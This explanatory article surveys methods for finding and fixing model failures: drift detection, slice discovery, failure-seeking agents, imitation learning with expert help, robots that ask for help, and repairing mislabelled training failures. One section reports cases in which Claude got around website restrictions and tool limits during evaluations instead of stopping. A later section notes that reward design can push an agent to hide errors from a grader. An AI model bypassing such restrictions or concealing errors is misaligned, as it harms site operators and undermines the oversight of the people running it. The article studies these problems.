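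A useful alarm also must not go off when a change in the data does no harm. On hospital records from later years, the model predicted deaths about as well as before, and D3M raised few alarms. When Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on data with a growing share of patients of other ages, accuracy fell and D3M detected the change.

The mathematical guarantees assume that the right answer for each input stays the same. If an advertiser adopts a broader definition of hate speech, the classifier will be wrong about some pages it used to get right, but its predictions and the amount of disagreement won't change. Nguyen and colleagues also prove that the method can fail, however large the batch, if the different versions can disagree as much about familiar inputs as about new ones. Training a more accurate model makes this less likely.

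D3M can also miss the raccoon dogs, because every version of the wildlife model might label them as badgers. An alarm applies to a whole batch, so someone still has to work out which inputs are causing the problem.

### From a pile of errors to a description

Slice discovery tries to find what a model's errors have in common, using labelled examples that the model wasn't trained on. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, explain that large networks often fit their training data almost perfectly, so the few errors left are a poor guide to how the model will do on new inputs.

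A program computes an embedding of each example, usually with a separate pretrained network, and then looks for clusters with many errors. A person looks through each cluster and describes what its members share, such as "animals photographed from behind at night". Finally, someone collects fresh examples that fit the description and measures the model's accuracy on them.

Methods differ mainly in how they form the clusters. Yu and colleagues turn the task into a single optimisation problem. Each of the $n$ examples gets a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1, and the program chooses the weights to maximise

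$$\sum_{i} w_i\,\ell_i+\lambda\sum_{i}\sum_{j} w_i w_j\,q_{ij}\qquad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i w_i\le \alpha n$$

The loss $\ell_i$ measures how bad the model's prediction is for example $i$, and $q_{ij}$ is 1 if example $j$ is among the nearest neighbours of $i$ and 0 otherwise. The first sum favours examples with high loss, and the second favours examples that are close together. The slice can contain at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the dataset.

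Suppose the program can select three examples. Three unrelated errors with a loss of 3 each score 9. Three errors with a loss of 2 each, all near neighbours of one another, score $6+6\lambda$. The program selects the related errors whenever $\lambda$ is above 0.5, even though each has a lower loss.

Yu and colleagues tested this on a benchmark with three types of weak group. Depending on the type, 47% to 61% of the ten examples ranked highest in the slice belonged to the right group. For Domino, an earlier method, the range was 36% to 53%. But a benchmark like this can only test for weaknesses that someone has already labelled, and it doesn't test whether a person looking at the slice would describe it correctly.

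Checking a description on fresh examples requires finding examples that fit it. Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, give the example of a developer who suspects that a classifier too often marks harmless comments about Muslims as toxic. Searching for "muslim" or "islam" misses comments that mention only Saudi Arabia or Turkey. Their tool, SemSlicer, uses a language model to judge whether each comment fits the description.

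Developers seem to need something like this. Yang and colleagues examined 20 popular projects on a platform for sharing model evaluations and found that developers grouped text almost entirely by properties that are easy to compute or already recorded, such as length or language. Many of the model weaknesses that researchers have suspected in published work, such as overly literal translation, can't be found that way.

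### People often misread a slice

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether slice discovery leads people to correct conclusions. They trained a model to detect everyday objects in photographs and chose five to study: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For each one, they produced four slices with Domino, four with another method, PlaneSpot, and four by picking at random from the photographs in which the model had missed the object. The random slices were the baseline, representing a developer browsing through errors.

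Fifteen computer science students with some machine learning experience each looked at 12 slices, without knowing which method had produced each one. For each slice, they saw 20 photographs and wrote a description of the group on which they thought the model did badly. That gave 180 descriptions, three for each slice.

Johnson and colleagues then searched for other photographs that matched each description and measured the model's accuracy on them. They counted a description as correct if accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower than for that kind of object in general. They left out 44 descriptions for which they couldn't find 15 matching photographs.

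| Source of the slice | Photographs that fitted the description, out of 20 | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 8.8 | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 12.8 | 49% |
| Domino | 12.9 | 73% |

Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. The study was small and involved one model and students rather than experts on the data, so the exact percentages might not hold in other settings. Even with the better method, more than a quarter of the descriptions were wrong.

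Descriptions that matched most of the photographs in a slice were no more likely to be correct. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs matched a student's description, it was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions based on Domino or PlaneSpot.

This can happen because slice discovery selects for errors. Suppose a model detects broccoli in 70% of all photographs that contain it, and also in 70% of photographs of broccoli on pizza. Out of 1,000 photographs of broccoli on pizza, it misses the broccoli in 300. A program that gathers 20 similar photographs with many errors could easily return 18 of those misses. Anyone looking at the 20 would conclude that the model can't recognise broccoli on pizza, though its detection rate across all 1,000 is the same as its overall rate.

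The students also interpreted the same slice differently. All three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the Domino and PlaneSpot slices, and all three disagreed on 30%. Johnson and colleagues recommend tools that let people test a description immediately and that look for counterexamples, since most existing tools retrieve examples similar to the ones the description was based on.

### Meteor: an agent that proposes and tests descriptions

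Karpathy thought a person had to intuit why tunnels were difficult for Tesla's network. Mobileye, which develops self-driving technology, has built an agent called Meteor to make and test such guesses. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua described Meteor in *Driving The Long Tail*, a company blog post from May 2026.

They argue that collecting more ordinary driving data is far too slow. If loss is proportional to the amount of data raised to the power −0.1, which they consider roughly typical of large networks, cutting the loss from one in a hundred to one in a million would take $10^{40}$ times as much data. Nobody has tested that relationship over anything like this range, but the general point is reasonable because most extra data shows uneventful driving.

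Meteor starts from a failure and proposes a cause. In one example, it proposed that the model needs to see a head, torso and legs to recognise a person, and does badly when something hides part of the body. The agent then writes database queries to find more cases, such as "Torso visible, no legs" and "Feet hidden by car hood". The database covers millions of hours of driving. A vision-language model has already described each clip in about 120 words and scored the clip for properties such as rarity and visibility.

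Next, Meteor ranks the search results, picks the most informative ones and runs the model on them. If the loss is significantly higher than average, Meteor accepts the hypothesis and passes the examples on for training. This test separates recurring weaknesses from one-off errors. When there are too few real recordings, another model generates realistic video and can show the same scene at night or in rain or snow.

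The post contrasts three objectives:

$$\text{average: }\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}[\ell(x,y)]\qquad \text{boosting: }\ \max_{(x,y)}\ \ell(x,y)\qquad \text{Meteor: }\ \max_{s}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim G(s)}[\ell(x,y)]$$

Here $\ell(x,y)$ is the model's loss on input $x$ with label $y$, $D$ is the data distribution, $s$ is a scenario described in words, and $G(s)$ is a source of variations on that scenario. The goal of training is to minimize the quantity in each case.

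Suppose a model's loss is 1 when it fails and 0 when it succeeds. It fails on 1% of ordinary clips and on 90% of clips that show a motorcyclist lying in the road, but only one clip in a million shows this. Eliminating the motorcyclist failures would lower the average loss by less than 0.000001, so ordinary training does little to correct them.

Classical boosting repeatedly gives more weight to the examples the model gets wrong, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua treat it as minimising the worst single loss. But a mislabelled clip can have a loss of 1 too, and the model can reduce that loss only by learning the wrong answer. Boosting is also limited to examples already in the training set, which may include very few fallen motorcyclists.

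Meteor's objective averages within each scenario before taking the maximum. One mislabelled clip of a pedestrian therefore hardly affects the average for pedestrian clips, which stays near 0.01. The fallen motorcyclist scenario scores 0.9, so training concentrates on it. Meteor then searches for the worst remaining scenario, which the next round of training aims to fix, and the two steps repeat.

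The maximum covers only scenarios that the agent can describe, and only variations that it can find or generate. It doesn't account for how often a scenario occurs or how dangerous it is. It also depends on how the agent words each scenario. For example, "a person" might have a low average loss even if "a person whose feet are hidden by a car hood" has a high one.

The reproducibility test guards against the students' mistake, provided the ranking isn't biased towards clips that the model gets wrong, but it can't show that the proposed cause is right. For instance, photographs of people behind cars may also be more crowded than average, and the crowding could be the real difficulty. A stricter test would compare these photographs with similar scenes where the whole body is visible.

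The post shows several scenarios that Meteor has found, including an airplane on a road, but it reports no measured gain in accuracy.

### AuditDM: training a model to write difficult questions

Meteor mainly searches for existing recordings. AuditDM (Liu, Mao and colleagues, *Differences That Matter*, December 2025) instead trains one vision-language model, the auditor, to compose questions and images that another vision-language model, the target, gets wrong.

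The auditor takes an image and writes a question about it. It can also write a caption that an image generator turns into a new image, or an instruction for editing the original. The target and a group of other models then answer the question. The auditor gets a reward of 1 if the target's answer differs in meaning from the group's and 0 otherwise. Reinforcement learning makes the auditor more likely to produce questions like those that earned a reward.

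This procedure needs no human labels, but it assumes that a question usually has an answer when the other models agree, and that the target is rarely right when all the others are wrong. Liu, Mao and colleagues checked 1,000 disagreements by hand. The target was wrong in 81.3% of them. In 11.5% the question was ambiguous and the target's answer was acceptable, and in 7.2% the image didn't contain the answer.

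In 20,000 attempts with a target of three billion parameters, the trained auditor found an error 91.1% of the time, compared with 21.4% for the same system without the training, using only instructions to write difficult questions. For this test, two large commercial models supplied the correct answers, and people settled disagreements between the models. The 91.1% looks too high because nearly a fifth of the apparent errors in the manual check weren't genuine. The comparison between the two versions is probably more reliable than either percentage.

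The auditor also found weaknesses that wouldn't show up in an overall score. A target with 28 billion parameters beat the three-billion version on most standard benchmarks, but on the auditor's questions it had more trouble with counting and colours and more often described things that weren't there.

Liu, Mao and colleagues then used auditors to generate training data for Gemma3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, and repeated the process once with new auditors. On the seven of their eight benchmarks that are scored out of 100, the model's average rose from 58.8 to 64.5. As a control, they trained the same model on the same starting images, with ordinary questions in place of the auditor's, and the average rose to only 59.7.

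The choice of images therefore explains little of the gain, but the control doesn't show how much of the rest comes from aiming at weaknesses. AuditDM also added new images and took its answers from a group of other models, so the target may have learned from these whether or not the questions were aimed at its weaknesses. A better control would have had the same group answer questions from an untrained auditor.

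Generating the questions and images takes a lot of compute. Training an auditor for Gemma3-4B and producing the data took 92 hours on 16 H100 AI chips. The results also vary by task. On a test about diagrams, new images made results worse, probably because the image generator couldn't draw accurate diagrams, but new questions about the existing diagrams helped.

### MedQ-Engine: searching by resemblance

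A system can also collect more examples of a weakness without describing it in words. In *MedQ-Engine*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026) did this for models that judge the quality of medical images, for example by detecting whether movement has blurred a scan. The images include MRI and CT scans, retinal photographs, and tissue slides.

The system runs the model five times on about 2,000 labelled development examples and keeps those the model gets wrong at least four times. This removes errors that come only from randomness in the model's answers. The system then clusters the persistent failures by both image and question, and searches about a million unlabelled images for ones that look similar to the centre of each cluster. It takes more examples for the skills on which the model has the highest error rates. GPT-4o drafts the labels, and experts check all of them in the first round and some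 in later rounds. Once the model has trained on the new examples, the system looks for failures again.

Training on 10,000 examples from MedQ-Engine raised the accuracy of a model with eight billion parameters from 60.1% to 78.2% on multiple-choice questions. Human experts scored 82.5%. Training on 10,000 randomly chosen examples gave 68.7%, and even 40,000 random examples gave a lower score than the 10,000 from MedQ-Engine.

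This comparison exaggerates the benefit of searching for failures because the random baseline also left out the expert checking, the system's method of writing questions and its filters for poor examples. When Liu, Ning and colleagues removed only the extra weight on weak skills, accuracy fell 3.3 percentage points, to 74.9%, compared with the 9.5-point gap between the full system and the random baseline. Removing only the human checks lowered it by 4.9 points.

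No experiment removed only the clustering, so its contribution is unknown. The search uses only the visual part of each prototype, which should work well when the failure has a distinctive appearance. If a model can recognise blur but can't judge its severity, similar images will help only if the new questions ask about severity.

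## When a robot or agent stops to ask a person

A robot's mistakes change what it encounters next, unlike the wildlife model's, which have no effect on which animal walks past the camera. If a program steering a kart drifts slightly too far left, its camera shows the edge of the track from an angle that never appeared in the human demonstrations it was trained on. The program is then more likely to make another mistake, which takes it even further from the demonstrations. A robot or agent therefore needs help with situations that its own errors create, sometimes while it is still in one.

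### DAgger: labels for the situations the learner reaches

Imitation learning trains a policy, which is a model that picks an action in each situation, to copy an expert. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain why plain copying goes wrong on long tasks. Suppose a task has $T$ steps, and the policy picks the wrong action with probability $\varepsilon$ in the situations that the expert encounters. In the worst case, the first mistake takes the policy somewhere unfamiliar, and every later action is wrong too. A first mistake at step $t$ then spoils $T-t+1$ steps, so the expected number of wrong actions is at most

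$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon\,(T-t+1)=\frac{\varepsilon\,T(T+1)}{2}$$

With $\varepsilon=0.001$ and 100 steps, that is about 5 wrong actions, compared with 0.1 if mistakes had no effect on later steps. Doubling the length of the task roughly quadruples the first number and doubles the second. Ross and colleagues give the general bound as $T^2\varepsilon$.

Their method, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), collects labels where the policy goes instead of where the expert goes:

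1. The expert performs the task, and the program records each situation along with the expert's action.
2. The program trains a policy on these records.
3. The policy performs the task, mistakes included.
4. The expert labels every situation the policy reached with the action it should have taken.
5. The program adds these labels to all the earlier ones, trains a new policy on the whole collection, and returns to step 3.

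After a fixed number of rounds, the developer keeps the policy that does best on separate validation runs. In early rounds, the expert can take some of the actions, so a poor first policy doesn't spend all its time in situations a better one would never reach.

The cost now exceeds the expert's by at most about $uT\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the error rate in the situations the policies reach. Here $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can always recover within a few steps, $u$ is a small constant and the bound grows in proportion to $T$. With $u=3$, the bound in the example above is 0.3 instead of 5. But if one wrong action can ruin the rest of the task, $u$ may be as large as $T$, and the guarantee is no better than the one for plain copying.

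Ross and colleagues tested this in a racing game, on a track floating in space that the kart could fall off. More laps of human driving didn't reduce the number of falls, because the laps were nearly identical and gave no examples of recovering from a mistake. With DAgger, which used one lap, or about 1,000 labelled images, per round, the kart almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after 15.

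In a second test, on Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. It always jumped well before an obstacle, so a policy that copied it often ended up pressed against one and had not learned how to get over it. DAgger collected labels for those positions. DAgger did slightly better when the expert took some of the early actions, probably because Mario was otherwise stuck in one place for much of the early data.

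Fifteen laps take about 15,000 labels, though, and many are for stretches that the policy already drives well. In robot-gated versions of DAgger, the robot decides when to hand control to a person. At each step it computes a score, such as how much a committee of policies disagrees about the next action, and it hands over when the score crosses a threshold. The person's actions before handing back become new training data, which shows how to recover from a situation the robot got into. This takes far less of the person's time, but it depends on the robot handing over at the right moments.

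### When a question is worth its cost

If $p$ is the probability that the robot's next action is wrong, it should ask when the expected cost of the error is greater than the cost of interrupting someone:

$$p\,C_{\text{error}}>C_{\text{ask}}$$

Suppose each question a kitchen robot asks takes up 50 cents' worth of a person's time. Someone tells it to put the bowl in the microwave, and there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. If there is a 5% chance that it picks the metal one and does $200 of damage, the expected cost of acting without asking is $10, so it should ask. If there is a 5% chance that it puts an apple core in the wrong bin, and fixing that costs $1, the expected cost is 5 cents, so it should carry on.

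The robot should ask about the microwave whenever the chance of error is above 0.25%, and about the bin only when it is above 50%. With a single confidence threshold for all actions, the robot would therefore ask too often about bins or too rarely about microwaves.

People also give wrong answers. If the person picks the wrong bowl 2% of the time, asking costs 50 cents plus an expected $4 of damage. That total of $4.50 is still less than $10, but the robot should now ask only when its own chance of error is above 2.25%.

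A robot that learns can also use the answer as a training label, which can make the question about the bin worth asking. The question costs 50 cents and saves only 5 cents today. But if training on the answer prevents the same error with the next 100 apple cores, it saves about $5 more. A robot new to a kitchen should therefore ask more often than it would under the rule for a single decision.

All of this requires a good estimate of $p$. If the model's estimate is 0.1% when the real chance of picking the metal bowl is 5%, the robot calculates an expected damage of 20 cents and doesn't ask. A language model's probabilities, like a classifier's, may be badly calibrated.

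### KnowNo: asking when more than one action is plausible

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that compensates for unreliable probabilities by checking them against past cases. It returns a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses it to build KnowNo, a system that decides when a robot should ask for help.

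In KnowNo, a language model takes a description of the scene and the instruction and generates four possible next actions. The program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and has the model choose among the letters A to E. The probabilities of single letters are easier to compare than those of whole sentences, because a sentence's probability depends on its length.

To calibrate the system, the researchers collected 400 scenarios and labelled the correct option in each. For scenario $i$, the score is $\kappa_i=1-f_i$, where $f_i$ is the probability the model gave to the correct option. A high score means the model gave the right action a low probability. For a success rate of $1-\varepsilon$ with $N$ scenarios, the program sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position

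$$k=\lceil (N+1)(1-\varepsilon)\rceil$$

Call this score $\hat q$. In a new scenario, the set of plausible actions contains every option with a probability of at least $1-\hat q$. If the set holds exactly one action, the robot carries it out. If it holds more, the robot asks the person to choose.

For a success rate of 85%, $k$ is 341. If the 341st score is 0.88, the set includes any option with a probability of at least 0.12. When the model gives 0.60 to the plastic bowl and 0.31 to the metal one, both qualify and the robot asks which to use. When it gives 0.93 to the plastic bowl, no other option can qualify, so the robot proceeds without asking.

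The guarantee follows from counting. If the new scenario comes from the same source as the 400 old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it falls in the first 341 places, so that the correct action is in the set, is 341/401, or just over 85%. (This is an average over possible calibration sets. Ren and colleagues use a slightly stricter threshold so that the guarantee holds for 99% of them.)

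This argument doesn't require the model's probabilities to be accurate. A worse model produces larger sets, so the robot asks for help more often. In the kitchen scenarios, KnowNo reached about the same rate of correct plans with two language models, but it asked for help 67% of the time with PaLM-2L and 86% of the time with GPT-3.5.

In an office kitchen, a real robot planned correctly in 62% of trials without help and in 87% with KnowNo. A simpler method, which adds options until their total probability reaches a chosen level, needed help in 81% of trials to do as well. When the robot had to sort several food items by a person's preferences, KnowNo raised the share of correct plans from 41% to 76%, but the robot asked at least one question in 92% of trials. These tasks were deliberately ambiguous, so a robot doing ordinary chores would probably ask less often.

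The central assumption is that new scenarios are independent draws from the same distribution as the calibration scenarios, so a robot calibrated in an office kitchen has no guarantee in a workshop. The guarantee also assumes that the person answers correctly, that the text describes every relevant object, and that the robot can physically do what it plans. The last assumption often failed in the kitchen, where the robot had a correct plan for 87% of tasks but completed only 76%.

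Even when every assumption holds, the 85% is an average over all scenarios, including those in which a person helped. In the kitchen, the robot acted alone in 33% of trials. The guarantee would still hold if the robot were wrong in almost half of those, provided it was never wrong in the trials where a person helped. For a robot that might start a fire, the error rate when it doesn't ask matters most, and developers have to measure that separately.

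If the robot trains on the answers it receives, the model's probabilities change and the old threshold no longer applies. The developer then needs to recalibrate on a random sample of scenarios, because the ones the robot asked about are harder than average. Labelling 400 scenarios took Ren and colleagues about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for longer ones.

### SAFE: noticing a failure while it happens

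KnowNo chooses between plans before the robot moves, so it can't detect failures during the movement, such as a cup slipping from the gripper. *SAFE* (2025) addresses this problem for vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and a written instruction and directly output a robot's movements. These models succeed on 80–90% of tasks like those in their training, but only about 30–60% of unfamiliar ones.

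The researchers looked at a model's internal features, the lists of numbers it computes just before producing a movement. During failed runs, these features tended to end up in the same region, even on different tasks. In one run, they moved into that region when the robot dropped a pot. The researchers trained a small network to turn the features into a failure score at each moment. The network adds less than a thousandth of a second per step.

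To test the detector on new tasks, they kept some out of its training, such as three of the 10 in one simulated benchmark and three of the 13 on a real robot. The figures below give the chance that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one, averaged over simulated benchmarks. Guessing would give 50%.

| Method | Tasks seen in training | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
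| Best measure based on token probabilities | 56% | 62% |
| Best measure based on distance between features | 81% | 74% |
| *SAFE*, simpler network | 81% | 78% |
| *SAFE*, network with memory | 82% | 77% |

The token-probability measures apply to only two of the four benchmarks, so the first row isn't strictly comparable with the others. Still, they did little better than guessing, and a robot that relied on them would often ask for help at the wrong time. *SAFE* did better, though on new tasks it ranked a successful run as more suspicious than a failed one about 22% of the time. Some methods that sample several possible movements beat *SAFE* on individual benchmarks, but sampling slows the robot down.

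The detector also uses conformal prediction, but differently from KnowNo. It uses the scores of successful runs to set an alarm threshold for each moment, so that at most a chosen share of such runs, say 10%, ever set off the alarm. This limits false alarms but not the number of failures the detector misses. The researchers calibrated the threshold on familiar tasks, so the limit may not hold on new ones.

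It is hard to say when a failure begins. The training labels record only whether a whole run succeeded, so in a failed run, training pushes the score up at every moment, including early ones when nothing had gone wrong. To judge whether alarms came in time, the researchers marked by hand when a person would think the robot had failed or needed help. Some alarms came before that point. But if a gripper misses an object because the arm approached at a bad angle, the failure could start with the approach, with the missed grasp, or when the robot goes on to place the object it isn't holding.

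The choice affects what the robot can learn from the person who takes over. In DAgger's terms, a late alarm may come when $u$ is already large and no correction can save the task. If the alarm comes during the approach, the person can demonstrate a better angle.

### How often language-model agents ask

Software agents have a similar problem, but they can ask their questions in words. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined about 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent, from late 2025 and early 2026. The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. According to a summary of the study by the software company Cosmic, the agent asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns on the most complex tasks, while people interrupted it in 7.1%.

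| Why Claude Code stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Asking more on harder tasks fits the decision rule, but it doesn't show that the agent asks at the right moments. Anthropic acknowledges that some questions may be unnecessary and that product features, such as a planning mode, may affect how often the agent asks. Claude also did the classifying.

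The reasons people interrupt the agent suggest that it misses some good opportunities to ask. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In some of these cases, the agent could presumably have asked first. Timing matters too, because if the agent works for an hour before asking which database to use, it may have to redo much of that work.

To measure whether an agent asks at the right times, researchers would need to know what would have happened if it had chosen differently. They could take a sample of its questions, have the agent continue from the same point without an answer, and count how often the result was wrong. They could also look for failed tasks in which one question would have prevented the failure. Rates of asking alone can't distinguish a careful agent from one that asks randomly but more often on long tasks.

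In an article on trustworthy agents, Anthropic distinguishes gaps in knowledge that an agent can fill through research from questions of preference or intent that only the user can settle. A programming agent can check which version of a library is installed, but it has to ask whether the user would prefer a faster program or a simpler one.

Some errors also matter more than others. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its programming interface are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. For most other actions, correcting a mistake later may take less effort than interrupting someone first. That leaves people free to focus on the few actions they can't undo. It also fits how experienced users work with Claude Code. They let it run without approving each action in more than 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users, but they interrupt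 it more often, in 9% of turns instead of 5%.

### Restrictions that the agent worked around

An agent should sometimes stop even when it has little doubt about what to do next. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude took actions it should not have taken on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In two of the four kinds of case, Claude got around a restriction or a limit on its tools instead of stopping. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company has nevertheless cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

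One common reason Claude Code stops is to ask for access it lacks, so the model can respond to this kind of obstacle by asking. These cases show that it doesn't do so reliably, but they aren't enough to estimate how often it fails to ask.

A better estimate of uncertainty wouldn't necessarily have helped. KnowNo asks when several actions look plausible, and *SAFE* raises an alarm when the task seems to be failing. An agent that has found a way past a restriction may have one clear next action and a high chance of completing the task, but it lacks permission, and going ahead may harm whoever runs the website. The decision rule covers this only if $C_{\text{error}}$ includes harm to other people and $p$ includes the chance that the action isn't allowed. If a rule clearly forbids an action, the agent should stop without making this calculation.

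### What training rewards teach an agent about asking

Anthropic trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous. Whether such training produces good questions depends on what the agent gains or loses by asking. In reinforcement learning, suppose each question costs the agent $k$ points, an error costs $L$ points if the grader notices it, and the grader notices a fraction $d$ of errors. An agent whose next action is wrong with probability $p$ then gets more reward on average by asking only when

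$$p\,d\,L>k$$

Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of making an error, loses 10 points for each error the grader notices, and loses 0.5 points for each question it asks. If the grader notices every error, acting without asking loses 2 points on average, so the agent learns to ask. If the grader notices only one error in ten, the average loss falls to 0.2 points and the agent learns not to ask. If the grader never notices errors, asking isn't worthwhile however unsure the agent is. If questions lose no points and the grader notices at least some errors, asking is worthwhile at the slightest doubt, and the agent learns to interrupt people constantly.

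The obvious remedy is to set $k$ to match the actual burden of an interruption and to catch more errors. If the grader catches only a tenth of errors, a developer could instead raise the penalty to 100, which gives the same average penalty per error. But rare, large penalties make training erratic and strengthen the incentive to hide errors from the grader. If nobody is there to answer during training, a question uses up a turn and gains nothing, so the agent may learn not to ask even if the developer set no penalty for asking.

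A reinforcement learning agent normally receives its reward automatically after each action. But when a person has to judge the work, each judgement takes time. Some research accounts for this by studying agents that see their reward only if they accept a penalty for asking.

Suppose an agent writes a weekly report in a format it knows is worth 0.5 points. An untried format is equally likely to be worth 0.7 or 0.2, an average of 0.45, so an agent that never asks for feedback has no reason to switch. Trying the new format once loses 0.05 points on average, and someone has to spend time reviewing the report. If one review is enough to show what the format is worth, there is a 50% chance that the agent can gain 0.2 points on every later report, for an expected gain of 0.1 points each. That adds up to 10 points if 100 reports are left, enough to justify even a long review, but only 0.2 points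 if two are left.

Feedback is therefore most valuable early, when the agent still has plenty of work left to apply it to. But if training rewards each report separately, the agent is penalized for requesting a review and gets no credit for the improvement in later reports, so it learns not to ask.

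## Checking found failures and training on them

Most ways of finding failures compare a model's answers with stored labels, and some of those labels are wrong. If the model is right and the label is wrong, the answer is counted as a failure, and training on that label teaches the model the wrong answer.

### Why wrong labels pile up among failures

Suppose the wildlife model answers a yes/no question, such as whether a photograph contains a fox. The model is wrong with probability $e$, the stored label is wrong with probability $\eta$, and the two errors are independent. Model and label disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, so the share of apparent failures that are really label errors is

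$$\frac{\eta(1-e)}{\eta(1-e)+e(1-\eta)}$$

If a model is wrong on 10% of 1,000 photographs and 5% of the labels are wrong, comparing its answers with the labels turns up 95 real failures and 45 correct answers with wrong labels, so about 32% of the apparent failures are label errors. The comparison misses five more failures where the model and the label agree on the same wrong answer. If the model improves until it is wrong only 2% of the time, the comparison turns up 19 real failures and 49 label errors. The share of label errors rises to 72% because the model fails less often while the labels stay the same.

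If the model tends to be wrong on the same photographs as the labels, more real failures stay hidden. The share then moves further from one-half, to below 32% or above 72% in these examples.

Qi and Wang (2026), in *When Repair Accuracy Misleads*, measured the problem on Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a model that answers questions about images. They used the annotations of two public photograph collections to generate 2.5 million minimal pairs, each made up of two yes/no questions about one photograph that differ in a single detail and have opposite answers, such as "Is the car above the skateboard?" and "Is the car below the skateboard?" The pairs tested object presence, colour, relative position, counting and negation. The model failed a pair if it got either answer wrong. It failed 22.2% of all pairs and 53.7% of those about position.

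One of the two researchers then checked 100 of these failures by hand. Only 45 were clear errors by the model, while 37 had wrong stored labels and 18 were ambiguous. The same researcher disagreed with the stored labels on only 16.6% of pairs sampled regardless of whether the model had failed.

### Three judges that don't see the label

Qi and Wang filtered the failures using three large commercial models as judges: Claude Sonnet 5, Seed2.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash. Each judge answered each question from the photograph, without seeing the stored label or the model's answer. Qi and Wang kept a pair only if the majority agreed with both stored labels.

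The judges approved 33.1% of 45,430 failures. In a separate sample drawn regardless of whether the model had failed, they approved 88.7% of the pairs it had answered correctly and 45.6% of those it had failed, as expected from the arithmetic.

Among the 100 failures checked by hand, the judges approved 35, of which 30 were real errors by the model. They rejected 36 of the 37 cases where the stored label was wrong, but also 15 of the 45 real errors. The researchers had used these 100 cases to calibrate the judges, so the filter may do somewhat worse on new ones. In 12 of the 15 real errors that the judges rejected, a majority of them contradicted the stored label, as the model had. A filter like this tends to remove mistakes that the judges would also make, so training on the remaining failures is unlikely to correct those mistakes.

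The model's own confidence was a poor substitute for the judges. It ranked a wrongly labelled pair as more suspicious than another failure only about 76% of the time.

### Corrective answers and replay

For training, a program turned each verified label into a short answer with a reason, such as "No, there is one truck, not six." The yes or no is only one token out of about eleven, so it contributes little to the loss. If an answer has $L$ tokens and the first one gets weight $w$ while the others get 1, the first token's share of the total weight is

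$$\frac{w}{w+L-1}$$

At the average length of 10.87 tokens, doubling one token's weight raises its share of the total weight from 9.2% to 16.9%. With this change, the share of held-out failures that the model repaired rose by 2.3 percentage points.

Training on a narrow set of examples can damage skills that the set doesn't exercise, which researchers call forgetting. The usual remedy is replay, which mixes in examples of what the model should still be able to do. Qi and Wang used 12,000 replay examples and 12,000 repair pairs. The replay examples included image descriptions, open questions and text-only instructions. For two-thirds of them, the target was the original model's own response, so training on these pulled the model back towards what it already did.

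Without replay, the model repaired slightly more failures but lost 8 to 15 points on three general tests. On one of these, about whether objects are present, it answered yes to 65% of the questions, up from 44%.

### What checking the labels changed

The researchers measured success in two ways. The first, the repair rate, is the share of held-out failures that the model gets right after training. The second uses 747 pairs sampled from everything the program had generated, which one of the researchers labelled without seeing the stored labels or any model's answers. The original model got many of these pairs right.

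| Training data | Repair rate on held-out failures | Accuracy on independently labelled pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 10.0% | 87.4% |
| Replay examples only | 9.9% | 85.3% |
| Unverified failures and replay | 76.0% | 80.8% |
| Verified failures and replay | 82.8% | 92.4% |
| Verified random pairs and replay | 73.4% | 92.0% |

The original model's repair rate isn't zero, probably because the instruction in the final test differed slightly from the one used to find the failures.

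Training on unverified failures made the model worse than the original, although its repair rate looked good. Most of the damage was to its handling of negation. Its accuracy on negated questions about objects that weren't in the photograph fell from 88.0% to 4.0%. The five general benchmarks that the researchers used during development didn't reveal this, because on each one the model scored within 0.7 points of the model trained on verified failures.

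Training on verified failures improved the model by 5.0 points overall. The gain came from questions about position, where accuracy rose from 66.7% to 96.8%. The original model had particular trouble with "above" and "below". On the other four question types combined, the repaired model scored 1.3 points lower than the original.

One person supplied all the human labels, and nobody checked them independently. That person couldn't label 153 of the 372 position pairs from the photograph, so the set contains only the clearer ones.

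### Why success on held-out failures overstates repair

Qi and Wang trained a simple classifier using only the text of each question, without the photograph. It answered 73.2% of the held-out failures correctly, only 9.6 percentage points below the repaired model. Held-out failures come from the same search as the training failures, so they share quirks of wording that a model can learn instead of learning to use the photograph.

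Negation is the clearest case. Each negation pair contains a plain question and its negated version, such as "Is there a toaster?" and "Is there no toaster?" If the toaster is there, the answers are yes and no. Always answering yes to the plain question and no to the negated one gets every pair about a present object right and every pair about an absent object wrong. Of the 300 held-out negation failures, 281 were about present objects, so this rule would score 93.7%, which is exactly what the question-only classifier scored. On the independently labelled pairs, half of which were about absent objects, the classifier scored 50%.

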